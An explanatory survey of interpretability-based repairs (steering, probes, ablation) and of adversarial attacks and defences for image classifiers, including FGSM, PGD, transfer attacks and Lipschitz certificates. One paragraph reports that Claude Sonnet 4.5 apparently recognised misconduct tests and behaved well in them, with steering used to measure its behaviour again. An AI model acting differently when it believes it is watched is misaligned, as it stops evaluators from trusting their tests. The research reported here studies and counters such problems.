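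A more basic problem is that the scoring counted an answer as catching a hazard only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call your doctor". The list missed answers like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list, Qwen caught 105 hazards instead of 65, so about half of the 79 "missed" hazards had probably been caught. That gain of 40 is larger than the 15 gained by the best steering. Basu and colleagues argue that the list doesn't bias the comparison, because they also used it to score the steered answers. But an answer that was already right can count as fixed if steering merely changes its wording, so it is unclear how many of the 19 fixes were real.

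### Actions that were not on the list

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) chose a fault that is easier to score. A slightly different Qwen setup browsed live websites and had to pick each action from a list, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, the model tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the options, although it could have clicked "Shop".

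A probe predicted these invented actions with an AUC of 0.80 before the model had written anything. The team then steered along a probe's direction just before the model named the target page element. This fixed 85.4% of the invented actions and broke 7.0% of the valid ones. Nearly a third of the actions had been invented, and the formula above gives a new error rate of 9.5%. If the model had invented fewer than about 7.6% of its actions, the same steering would have broken more actions than it fixed.

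The 85.4% figure is the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and it probably comes from only 41 invented actions. Doubling the strength fixed nothing and broke 96.9% of valid actions. An action counted as fixed if it was on the list, whether or not it helped to find a car.

The repair was also sensitive to formatting. When the team presented the options as a numbered list instead of the original JSON, the same steering fixed 58.1% and again broke 7.0%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain with so few cases, but the steering direction seems to have captured something about the layout as well as the fault.

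Changing individual components worked much less well. The best of dozens of combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of three MLP blocks, the parts of the network that process each position separately. This combination fixed 8.9% of invented actions and broke 2.4% of valid ones.

A company with this problem would hardly need interpretability to catch it, because the program that gives the model its list can check each answer against the list and prompt the model again if the answer isn't on it. But this would not make the model choose well, and Aghzal and colleagues mainly wanted to know why it fails.

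### One wrong minus sign

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studies a fault that is very easy to locate. In a long calculation, a language model writes one wrong sign and gets everything else right. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B gave a determinant, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers, as 323 instead of 83 because it wrote a minus where it needed a plus.

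The team collected 3,253 right and wrong solutions to determinant and integration-by-parts problems from five open models. They read each layer's activations as if that layer were the last, to see which sign the model would write. In 70% to 100% of the errors, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead over the other sign was largest in the last quarter of the network. The team then subtracted a "minus" direction at the layers that contributed most.

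| Model | Minus signs flipped in wrong solutions (determinants / integrals) | Minus signs flipped in right solutions (determinants / integrals) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% / 54% | 59% / 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% / 76% | 63% / 75% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% / 4% | 1% / 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% / 81% | 95% / 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% / 37% | 42% / 0% |

A random direction of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 signs, so the minus direction clearly has an effect. But it mostly removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong. On new integrals, it flipped 13 of Llama's 14 minus signs in wrong solutions, but it also flipped every minus sign in the right ones. It flipped a useful share of the errors and left the right answers alone only on Qwen's integrals. Even there, the team replayed old solutions and scored only the one sign, so the figures don't show how many final answers would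 have been right.

Locating the fault in Phi did not lead to a repair. Its errors were the most consistently late of the five models, and steering had almost no effect on them. In a typical determinant error, the sign it wrote scored 17.8 higher than the other sign, making it about 50 million times as probable. About 15 layers contributed to that lead, but ablating the top 15 reduced it by only 1.34.

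Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Peter Hase and others, which found that tracing a fact to a place in the network does not predict where editing the weights will succeed.

### Why a diagnosis may not give a repair

Locating a fault may not be enough to repair it, partly because a model can contain the right information and not use it. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked small models to count how often "apple" appeared in a list. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 when there were ten, although a probe could read the right count from every layer. Venkatesh traced the 8 to one late MLP block and set that block's output to zero. This corrected none of the wrong answers. The model still answered 8 for lists with 9, 10 or 11 apples, and it answered 16 for lists with 12 or 15. It also answered 7 for a list with eight apples,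 which it had counted correctly before the change.

In these prompts the count rises with text length, so the probe may only have been detecting length. Venkatesh did find a repair for the larger Llama-3.2-3B, where separating the words with commas instead of spaces changed the model's answer from 14 to the correct 10.

A computation can also be spread across several components, as it was in Phi, so that the others still produce the same answer when one is removed. The inputs can be redundant too. When Aghzal and colleagues corrupted the list of options, the web agent could often recover a valid choice from its record of earlier steps. An engineer who tested only the list might wrongly conclude that the choice didn't depend on it.

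Features that serve several functions cause a different problem, because changing them affects more than the fault. The minus direction is a clear example. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that many proposed features are non-specific in this way, and that the same intervention often has different effects on similar inputs.

Their other complaint is that several explanations can fit the same evidence. They imagine a translation model whose training texts mention male doctors, but no female doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for all of these doctors and makes the translation masculine could represent "doctor" or "male". The model is inferring gender from the profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". The training texts can't show which concept it represents, but testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor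 could.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a case in which a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Two features associated with green were active on the same word, and the texts that activated them most looked alike. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other left the answer unchanged because that feature mainly affected the numerical colour codes used in programming.

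Anthropic then tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could pick out the effective feature in ten such groups of lookalikes. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, its average ranking was 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activated each feature, and 0.355 when it also saw which words and later features each candidate promoted. Engineers who rely on labels to choose which features to steer should expect to choose wrongly quite often.

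Lee and colleagues respond that a claim about a model's internals should meet three criteria. It should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism turns up in repeated runs and on different kinds of input; and predictive, meaning that researchers can use it to predict what the model will do in untried cases. They rated SAEs, concept bottlenecks (models with a layer of named concepts, like Steerling), attention maps and probes, and judged that none currently meets all three.

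The sign-error study comes fairly close. Agarwal and colleagues fixed their predictions and pass marks before scoring the new cases, and 23 of 29 predictions held, including one that steering would fail on Phi. Good scientific practice can therefore show that a repair won't work before anyone ships it, but it doesn't supply a better one.

### Whether interpretability is actionable

The case for interpretability is stronger if we count repairs to data and concepts. In a large collection of everyday photos, SPIRE found 29 pairs of objects in which hiding the second object often changed whether the network detected the first. Retraining reduced the average difference in detection of the first object between photos with and without the second by 14%. The network's score on the original test photos fell slightly, from 64.1 to 63.7 out of 100.

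The method did much better with a network that recognised runways by the aeroplanes on them. The network's score on photos where aeroplanes were no longer a clue rose from 48.9 to 83.2, while its score on the original photos fell from 95.0 to 92.8. A small loss on the original photos is expected because aeroplanes do help identify runways there, just as the hospital was a useful cue for the pneumonia network.

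An advantage of data repair is that it can be done without knowing which layer or feature carries the cue. It still requires someone to judge that the cue is spurious, and a way to produce examples without it. Plumb and colleagues relied on photos in which people had already outlined every object.

Lee and colleagues accept that some repairs through concepts have worked. A 2024 project called Sieve used SAE features to improve a model's code on tasks involving regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. A 2020 network graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first predicting medical concepts, and its grades improved considerably when experts corrected those concepts. The grade depended on the concepts, so correcting them could correct the grade. In Steerling, by contrast, the concepts contributed very little to the answer, and 99.92% of their activations were below 0.01.

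Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, proposes a different standard in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda argues that attempts to reverse-engineer whole models have been of little practical use, and that researchers should judge a method by its results on a measurable proxy for something they care about. Nanda's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in tests for misconduct, apparently because it could recognise the tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so this crude form of steering let researchers measure its behaviour again, although it didn't repair anything.

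Nanda's team also found that SAEs helped researchers come up with explanations nobody had thought of. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple probes and steering vectors worked better. That fits the ranking of methods in Basu and colleagues' results, though their SAE was too poor for those results to be strong evidence.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists pragmatic interpretability as one of six research orientations, alongside an "ambitious" one that aims for complete understanding. The survey leaves open whether current methods are good enough for the failures that matter most to safety. The pragmatic standard is weak here because success on one task may not carry over to another. The web-agent steering easily passed its original test but lost much of its effect when the list changed format.

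Basu and colleagues suggest that, without steering, their probe could run alongside the model and send suspicious cases to a clinician. This requires only that the probe keep distinguishing hazards from harmless cases. Before relying on it, a clinic would have to test it on a large set of real patient messages, because the study's 200 real messages contained only 12 hazards.

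## Why small input changes can overturn a prediction

Reformatting a list of options weakened the web agent's repair, even though nobody had chosen the new format to cause trouble. An attacker who chooses the change deliberately can often change an image classifier's prediction with an alteration too small for a person to notice. This is largely because an image contains thousands of numbers, and the attacker can shift each one slightly in whichever direction does the most damage, so the small effects add up.

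### How far a score can move

Let s(x) be the margin of the model's original answer over the runner-up. The answer flips when s falls below zero. If g is the gradient of s, a small change δ to the input gives

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + g·δ

The dot product g·δ multiplies the change in each input by that input's gradient and adds the results. How far it can lower the margin depends on the threat model, and researchers mostly use two. Under the ℓ∞ threat model, the attacker may change every number in the image, but none by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 threat model, ε limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squares), so the attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5 would let an attacker change one of them by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009 each.

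Under ℓ∞, the attacker does best by moving every input the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. Input i then lowers it by ε|gᵢ|, and the total drop is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Under ℓ2, the attacker does best by moving straight against the gradient, and the drop is ε times the gradient's length. Both are cases of Hölder's inequality:

|g·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ × ‖g‖∗ ≤ ε‖g‖∗

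Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change in the threat model's norm, and ‖g‖∗ is the gradient's dual norm, which is the sum of absolute values if the threat model uses ℓ∞ and the ordinary length if it uses ℓ2. To first order, an attack can move the margin by at most ε‖g‖∗, and an attacker who knows the gradient can reach that limit.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, rearrange the inequality to give the smallest change that can flip the answer:

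‖δ‖ ≥ s(x) / ‖g‖∗

A large margin and a small gradient both make a prediction harder to overturn. With more than two possible answers, the attacker can pick the rival with the smallest ratio of margin to gradient size, which is not always the runner-up. This ratio only estimates how large a change is needed, because the gradient changes as the input moves. A guarantee has to use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change.

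Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) worked out how the Lipschitz constant grows with the number of inputs d in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. For wide networks with random weights, it grows roughly in proportion to d under ℓ∞ and to √d under ℓ2. The two rates are consistent, since changing each of d inputs by ε produces a change of ℓ2 length ε√d. The result describes networks at the start of training and does not cover trained ones.

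### Random changes and chosen changes

Take a linear model with 10,000 inputs, in which every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The gradient of a linear model is just its weights, so the approximation above is exact. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the attacker may change each input by 0.01, which is two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change to lower the margin, the total drop is

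10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1.0

The margin falls from 0.5 to −0.5 and the answer flips. Half the change per input would have brought it to zero.

If each change has a random sign instead, every input still moves the margin by 0.0001, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical total shift is the standard deviation, √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. Flipping the answer would take a shift 50 times as large, and the chance of that is below e^(−1250), a decimal with more than 500 zeros after the point. Testing this model with random noise would therefore almost certainly not reveal an error, even though the attack causes one on the first attempt.

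The chosen change and the random one are exactly the same size under both threat models and differ only in direction. With n inputs, the chosen change has √n times the effect of the random one, which is 100 times here and would be 10 times with 100 inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general result that the attack moves a linear model's score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. They suggest this surprises people because they live in three dimensions and aren't used to hundreds of small effects adding up.

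Stability under random noise is very weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker, though it is still a sensible test for a model that will receive grainy camera images. Training with random noise also gives little protection. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while randomly adding or subtracting 0.25 at each pixel. It misclassified 86.2% of attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a similar network trained without noise. A network trained with noise drawn uniformly from between −0.25 and 0.25 misclassified 90.4%.

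An attacker doesn't need to know the weights perfectly. In the linear example, someone who got 75% of the weights' signs right would move the margin by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, just enough to bring it to zero.

### Two standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear calculation to a deep network. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the gradient of the loss for the right answer y with respect to every pixel, and keeps only the signs. Each pixel then moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

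x′ = x + ε sign(∇L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one forward and one backward pass. For ℓ2, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, reports that FGSM gave error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for ε between 2 and 32 brightness steps. Increasing ε sixteenfold made little difference, which suggests that the gradient at the original image soon becomes a poor guide as the image changes.

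Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the limit whenever a step goes outside it. Under ℓ∞, Π clips every pixel to within ε of its original value. Under ℓ2, it scales the whole change down to length ε. To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the right one.

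In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) ran projected gradient descent (PGD) for ten steps of 2/255 with a limit of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes. Ten steps of that size could change a pixel by 20 brightness levels, but the projection limits the change to 8. The attack still produced the chosen wrong answer 99.6% of the time. When PGD fails, a better search might have succeeded, so accuracy under attack can overstate a model's robustness.

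### Attacks without the weights

Both methods need the gradient, which a black-box attacker can't compute directly. If the model's outputs include scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring their effect on the scores, but this takes many queries.

An attacker can also train a separate network on similar data, attack that one, and send the resulting image to the real target. This works because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transfer. In Nakkiran's tests, 52.1% of ℓ∞ attacks produced the same wrong answer in a newly trained network of the same design, as did 82.5% of attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 2.5. Goodfellow and colleagues tested twelve digit-reading networks that pooled their answers. The group's error rate was 91.1% on attacks designed for the whole group and 87.9% on attacks designed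 for only one member. Keeping the weights secret or averaging several models is therefore rather weak protection.

### Are networks too linear?

The arithmetic explains how an attack can succeed, but not why training produces networks that are so sensitive. One account attributes the sensitivity to superposition, in which features overlap inside a layer. The longest-running debates have been about the roles of linearity, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and the data.

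Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they are too linear. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so small effects add up much as they do in the linear example. Researchers had earlier suspected that the networks were too non-linear, with adversarial examples scattered through the input space in tiny pockets.

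This explains why a single gradient step can be enough to change a prediction, and why simple linear models are vulnerable too. A linear digit classifier got 99.9% of attacked images wrong. The same idea could also explain why attacks transfer between models, because models trained for the same task would learn similar weights and so share harmful directions. When a deep network and a simple linear model both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

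A later test counts against the literal version of this claim. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every linear piece along a line between two inputs. An image and its FGSM version usually lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear account. That conclusion seems a bit strong, because neighbouring pieces can have similar slopes, and the attack only requires the slopes to agree roughly.

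The remedy Goodfellow and colleagues drew from their account, making networks less linear, also looks doubtful. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the decision boundary, the surface where a model's answer changes. Training on adversarial examples moved this surface away from the images and made it flatter.

### Boundaries that are close in many directions

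Paiton and colleagues also checked whether adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each new direction. Random mixtures of these directions usually met the boundary at similar distances, although the distance was sometimes much greater. These results are good evidence against isolated pockets and help explain why an attacker with only a rough idea of the gradient can succeed. The training method affected the distances much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

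Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why images lie so close to others that the network classifies differently. They consider the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in nearly every direction, then any image, including a photo of a dog, is likely to be close to it.

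They estimated the set's dimension by collecting samples from it and computing

(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

where λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction. Ten equal variances and no others would give 10. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers, and for a standard network each class had a dimension of about 3,060. Real photos of one class had a dimension of about 10. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, they calculated that the squared distance from a random point to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises to the maximum.

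If the account is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes, and this held across 18 networks. In the most robust, the classes had around 250 dimensions, still far more than real photos have.

The sampling method may explain part of this. Each sample started as random noise and was adjusted until the network was 90% confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops after a small adjustment and the sample is still almost pure noise, which raises the measured dimension. So a high dimension could be another symptom of fragility rather than its cause. A high dimension also doesn't explain why an attack made for one network can produce the same wrong answer in another, unless different networks have boundaries in similar places.

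### Useful patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They use "feature" for any function f that turns an input into a number, which is broader than a direction in activation space. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

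average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst change that the threat model permits:

average of min y·f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The linear example shows how one can arise. Suppose each of the 10,000 inputs leans towards the right answer by 0.005 on average, with random variation of 0.1. Any single input is a very weak clue, but together they give an average margin of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the model is almost never wrong on ordinary inputs. Yet an attacker who moves each input by 0.01 reverses all of these clues. The model can have this weakness even when training works correctly, because the clues are real and ordinary training rewards the model for using them.

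To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used PGD to alter each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network misclassified it as a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. They chose the target at random in one version of the dataset and by a fixed rule in the other, so that every cat might become a "deer". To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photos with the wrong labels.

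They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered photos with the correct labels. The networks scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing. The second result is more striking because a network that learned what the pictures visibly show would call cats deer and get almost everything wrong. Some of the patterns added by the attack must therefore also help to recognise real deer.

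This would explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data would pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned best from the relabelled images. The linear and geometric accounts do not predict the relabelling result.

### What the replies changed

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the attack had added faint traces of visible, robust features to the images. A linear classifier limited to robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-target images, so leakage explains some of the 63.3% result. After training on the fixed-rule images, it scored 6.81%, which is below chance, so leakage casts less doubt on the 43.7% result.

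Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. The method changes an image so that one network misclassifies it while ten others, trained separately, still classify it correctly. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% transferred to a new network. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, accuracy on correctly labelled photos was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary PGD.

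Nakkiran also designed a classification problem with no non-robust features. The images are black or white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained until it fitted nearly every label, including the wrong ones, its predictions changed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that adversarial examples can also be "bugs", flaws in one particular network. But they claimed that removing the bugs would not be enough, because a bug-free network would still learn useful non-robust features. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer and that a new network trained on them learned nothing useful, which supports their explanation of transfer.

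That left open how common each kind is. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, first repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then attacked one network and looked at how four others, identical except for their random starting weights, responded to the same images. If the others barely respond, the attack has probably exploited a bug. They counted a response as negligible if it was less than a tenth of the usual difference between images of the two classes.

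When changes were limited to 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on a standard network fell below that threshold, compared with only 0.2% at 8/255. The smallest attacks seem to exploit bugs, while attacks of the usual size mostly change features that the networks share. The bugs were also fragile. Random crops, flips and similar adjustments returned 85.7% of deliberately non-transferring examples to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary ones. The method would undercount bugs if networks of the same design share some quirks that have nothing to do with the data, which it can't rule out.

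*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained on labels with networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features that were useful for one kind of training were not useful for the others, and attacks transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. This suggests that the features depend on how a network learns as well as on the data.

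More recent work extends the idea beyond attacks. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports non-robust features in medical data, so a network could be relying partly on patterns in a scan that no radiologist would recognise. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to non-robust features. If that is right, these features can also cause errors when there is no attack.

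### How well models withstand attacks

Standard training still gives almost no protection. Crawford and colleagues' standard network classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 66.5% when each pixel could change by 1/255 and 3.7% at 3/255. Networks trained on adversarial examples withstand such changes much better but are somewhat less accurate on unaltered images, with 87.8% correct in the same study.

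| Source | Network and images | Attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Standard, handwritten digits | One step, ε = 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | Standard, CIFAR-10 | One step, ε = 0.1 on rescaled pixels | 12.9% |
| Crawford and colleagues, 2026 | Standard, CIFAR-10 | 100 PGD steps, ε = 8/255 | 0.7% |
| Crawford and colleagues, 2026 | Trained on attacks, CIFAR-10 | 100 PGD steps, ε = 8/255 | 61.6% |
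| Salvatore and colleagues, 2026 | Standard, CIFAR-10 | Several strong attacks, ε = 8/255 | 0% |
| Salvatore and colleagues, 2026 | A robust network from 2023, CIFAR-10 | Several strong attacks, ε = 8/255 | 71.07% |

The 2014 figures are not directly comparable with the others, because the limits were different and a single step is a weaker attack. Even so, standard networks have not become robust as a side effect of becoming more accurate. The 71.07% comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. It means that the network is wrong or an attack succeeds on nearly three images in ten, on a task with small pictures and ten possible answers. The protection also depends heavily on the limit. Crawford and colleagues' robust network fell from 61.6% at 8/255 to 14.2% at 16/255.

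Salvatore and colleagues provide less direct evidence for models that handle both images and text. They studied CLIP, which gives a real photo and a vague caption such as "an image of a cat" a matching score of about 0.3. Starting from noise, they produced images that scored at least 0.6 for "a photo of a bedroom" but still looked like noise to a person. They could do the same for a caption of random letters. The set of matching images had a dimension of more than 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photos. These results make it unlikely that training on a huge collection of captioned images has removed the problem, although they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

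## Limiting sensitivity: robust training and guarantees

An engineer can make a prediction harder to change by widening its margin, or by reducing how fast the margin can shrink as the input changes. Adversarial training aims to do both by attacking the model during training. It often works well, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist untried attacks. Other methods guarantee that no input change below a certain size can alter a prediction, but the sizes are still small.

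### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner "max" is the attack and the outer "min" is the training, and in practice the algorithm alternates between them. For each batch, it runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on every image to find a change δ that raises the loss. It then computes the loss on the altered images, with their original labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It computes the attacks on the next batch using the updated weights.

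The linear model with 10,000 inputs is almost never wrong without an attack, but almost always wrong once an attacker moves each input by 0.01. A second model could ignore those inputs and use only a new one, with a weight of 1. This new input is 0.5 when it points to the right answer, which it does 90% of the time, and −0.5 when it points to the wrong one. The attack reduces the second model's margin by only 0.01, so the model is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Ordinary training therefore favours the model with 10,000 inputs, while adversarial training favours the model with one.

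Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, call adversarial training the most effective of the defences that researchers can test only by attacking them. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because PGD may miss the input change that raises the loss most. When it does, training minimises a loss smaller than the true worst-case loss, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*.

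Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. With ten PGD steps per image, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. *Generalist++* (2025) used three steps instead of ten on ImageNet for this reason. Robust training also needs more data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes "robust overfitting", where further adversarial training keeps improving results on attacked training images but worsens them on attacked test images.

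Training on more images improves robustness, up to a point. One network reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to Brau and colleagues, its developers estimated that accuracy would level off at about 90% and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many.

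### The accuracy that robust models give up

In the linear example, robustness reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs from nearly 100% to 90%, because the robust model has to ignore clues that are real but easy to reverse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 adversarially trained networks by comparing each one's accuracy on unaltered images with that of a standard network. Where a standard result had been published for exactly the same design, the average loss was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and 4.0 points with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. It was 8.5 points on ImageNet at ℓ∞ 4/255, and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 (small images in 100 classes) at ℓ∞ 8/255.

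Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published sources, so these are not controlled experiments. About a quarter of the CIFAR networks were also trained on extra data, which probably makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is.

Whether robust training must reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs depends on the data. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Dimitris Tsipras and others that found the loss to be inherent, and it is in examples like the linear one. But standard adversarial training can evidently reduce accuracy more than necessary. On ImageNet, the method in *Generalist++* raised a network's accuracy on unaltered photos from 64.02% to 65.48% and slightly improved its accuracy under attack.

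### Penalising steep slopes

When ε is small, the worst loss is roughly

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖∇L(x)‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm, the sum of absolute values under an ℓ∞ limit. This suggests a cheaper method, which is to add the size of the gradient to the training loss as a penalty. The computer then has to differentiate the gradient itself, but it doesn't have to run a ten-step attack on every image.

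The penalty controls the slope only at the training examples, and a function can be flat at an image and steep just beside it. To address this, Khan and colleagues add random noise to each training image and penalise the network whenever its activations change by more than a chosen multiple of the noise's size. They combine this with a classifier that compares the activations with those of typical examples. On handwritten digits, the combined method kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.20, while networks without the penalty almost completely failed. But random noise rarely points in the most harmful direction, so a network can incur little penalty and still be steep somewhere. The team therefore describes the robustness as empirical, not certified.

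### A guarantee from the margin

A guarantee needs a limit on the slope everywhere, which is what the Lipschitz constant L provides. Let F(x) be the list of scores for all the possible answers. If F has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2, then for any change δ

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

Call the change in the scores u, and suppose the model's answer is y. Its margin over a rival answer j changes by u_y − u_j. The length of u is at most L‖δ‖, and the attacker does best by splitting that length equally, lowering the score for y by L‖δ‖/√2 and raising the score for j by the same amount. The margin then falls by √2·L‖δ‖. It can't reach zero as long as this is less than the margin, so the answer is safe from every change shorter than

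R = margin / (√2·L)

The argument holds for every rival class, because the margin is the gap to the closest one. With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the radius R is 1/1.414, or about 0.71. A change of that length could alter one of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.71, or all of them by about 0.013, which is roughly three brightness steps.

If L is known, the certificate requires only one run of the model and holds against every attack within the radius, including ones nobody has invented. However, Brau and colleagues stress that the certificate covers stability, not correctness. If the model is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it will also be wrong about nearby images.

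A small L indicates robustness only if the margin is not proportionally small. Dividing all the scores by 100 makes L 100 times smaller, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor, so the radius and every decision stay the same. A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness either, as Brau and colleagues illustrate with one CIFAR-10 image. A standard network had a margin of 10.2 on the image, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have L = 1 had a margin of only 0.34 but a certified radius of about 0.24.

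### Why L is hard to find

The simplest way to bound L is to multiply the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so it doesn't raise the bound. Ten layers of norm 2 give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and a margin of 1 then guarantees a radius of only 0.0007.

The true constant may be far smaller than the product of the layer norms. Suppose every odd layer doubles the first of two activations and halves the second, and every even layer does the opposite. Each layer has norm 2, but each pair of layers cancels out, so the network has L = 1 and the true radius is about 0.71. The product is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most.

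Dirksen and colleagues show how large the gap can become with depth. Some earlier upper bounds on L for networks with random weights grew exponentially with the number of layers. When these networks are wide and have no biases (constants added at each layer), the true L grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the number of layers. Trained networks may behave differently. Computing L exactly is impractical for large networks because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) therefore uses the product.

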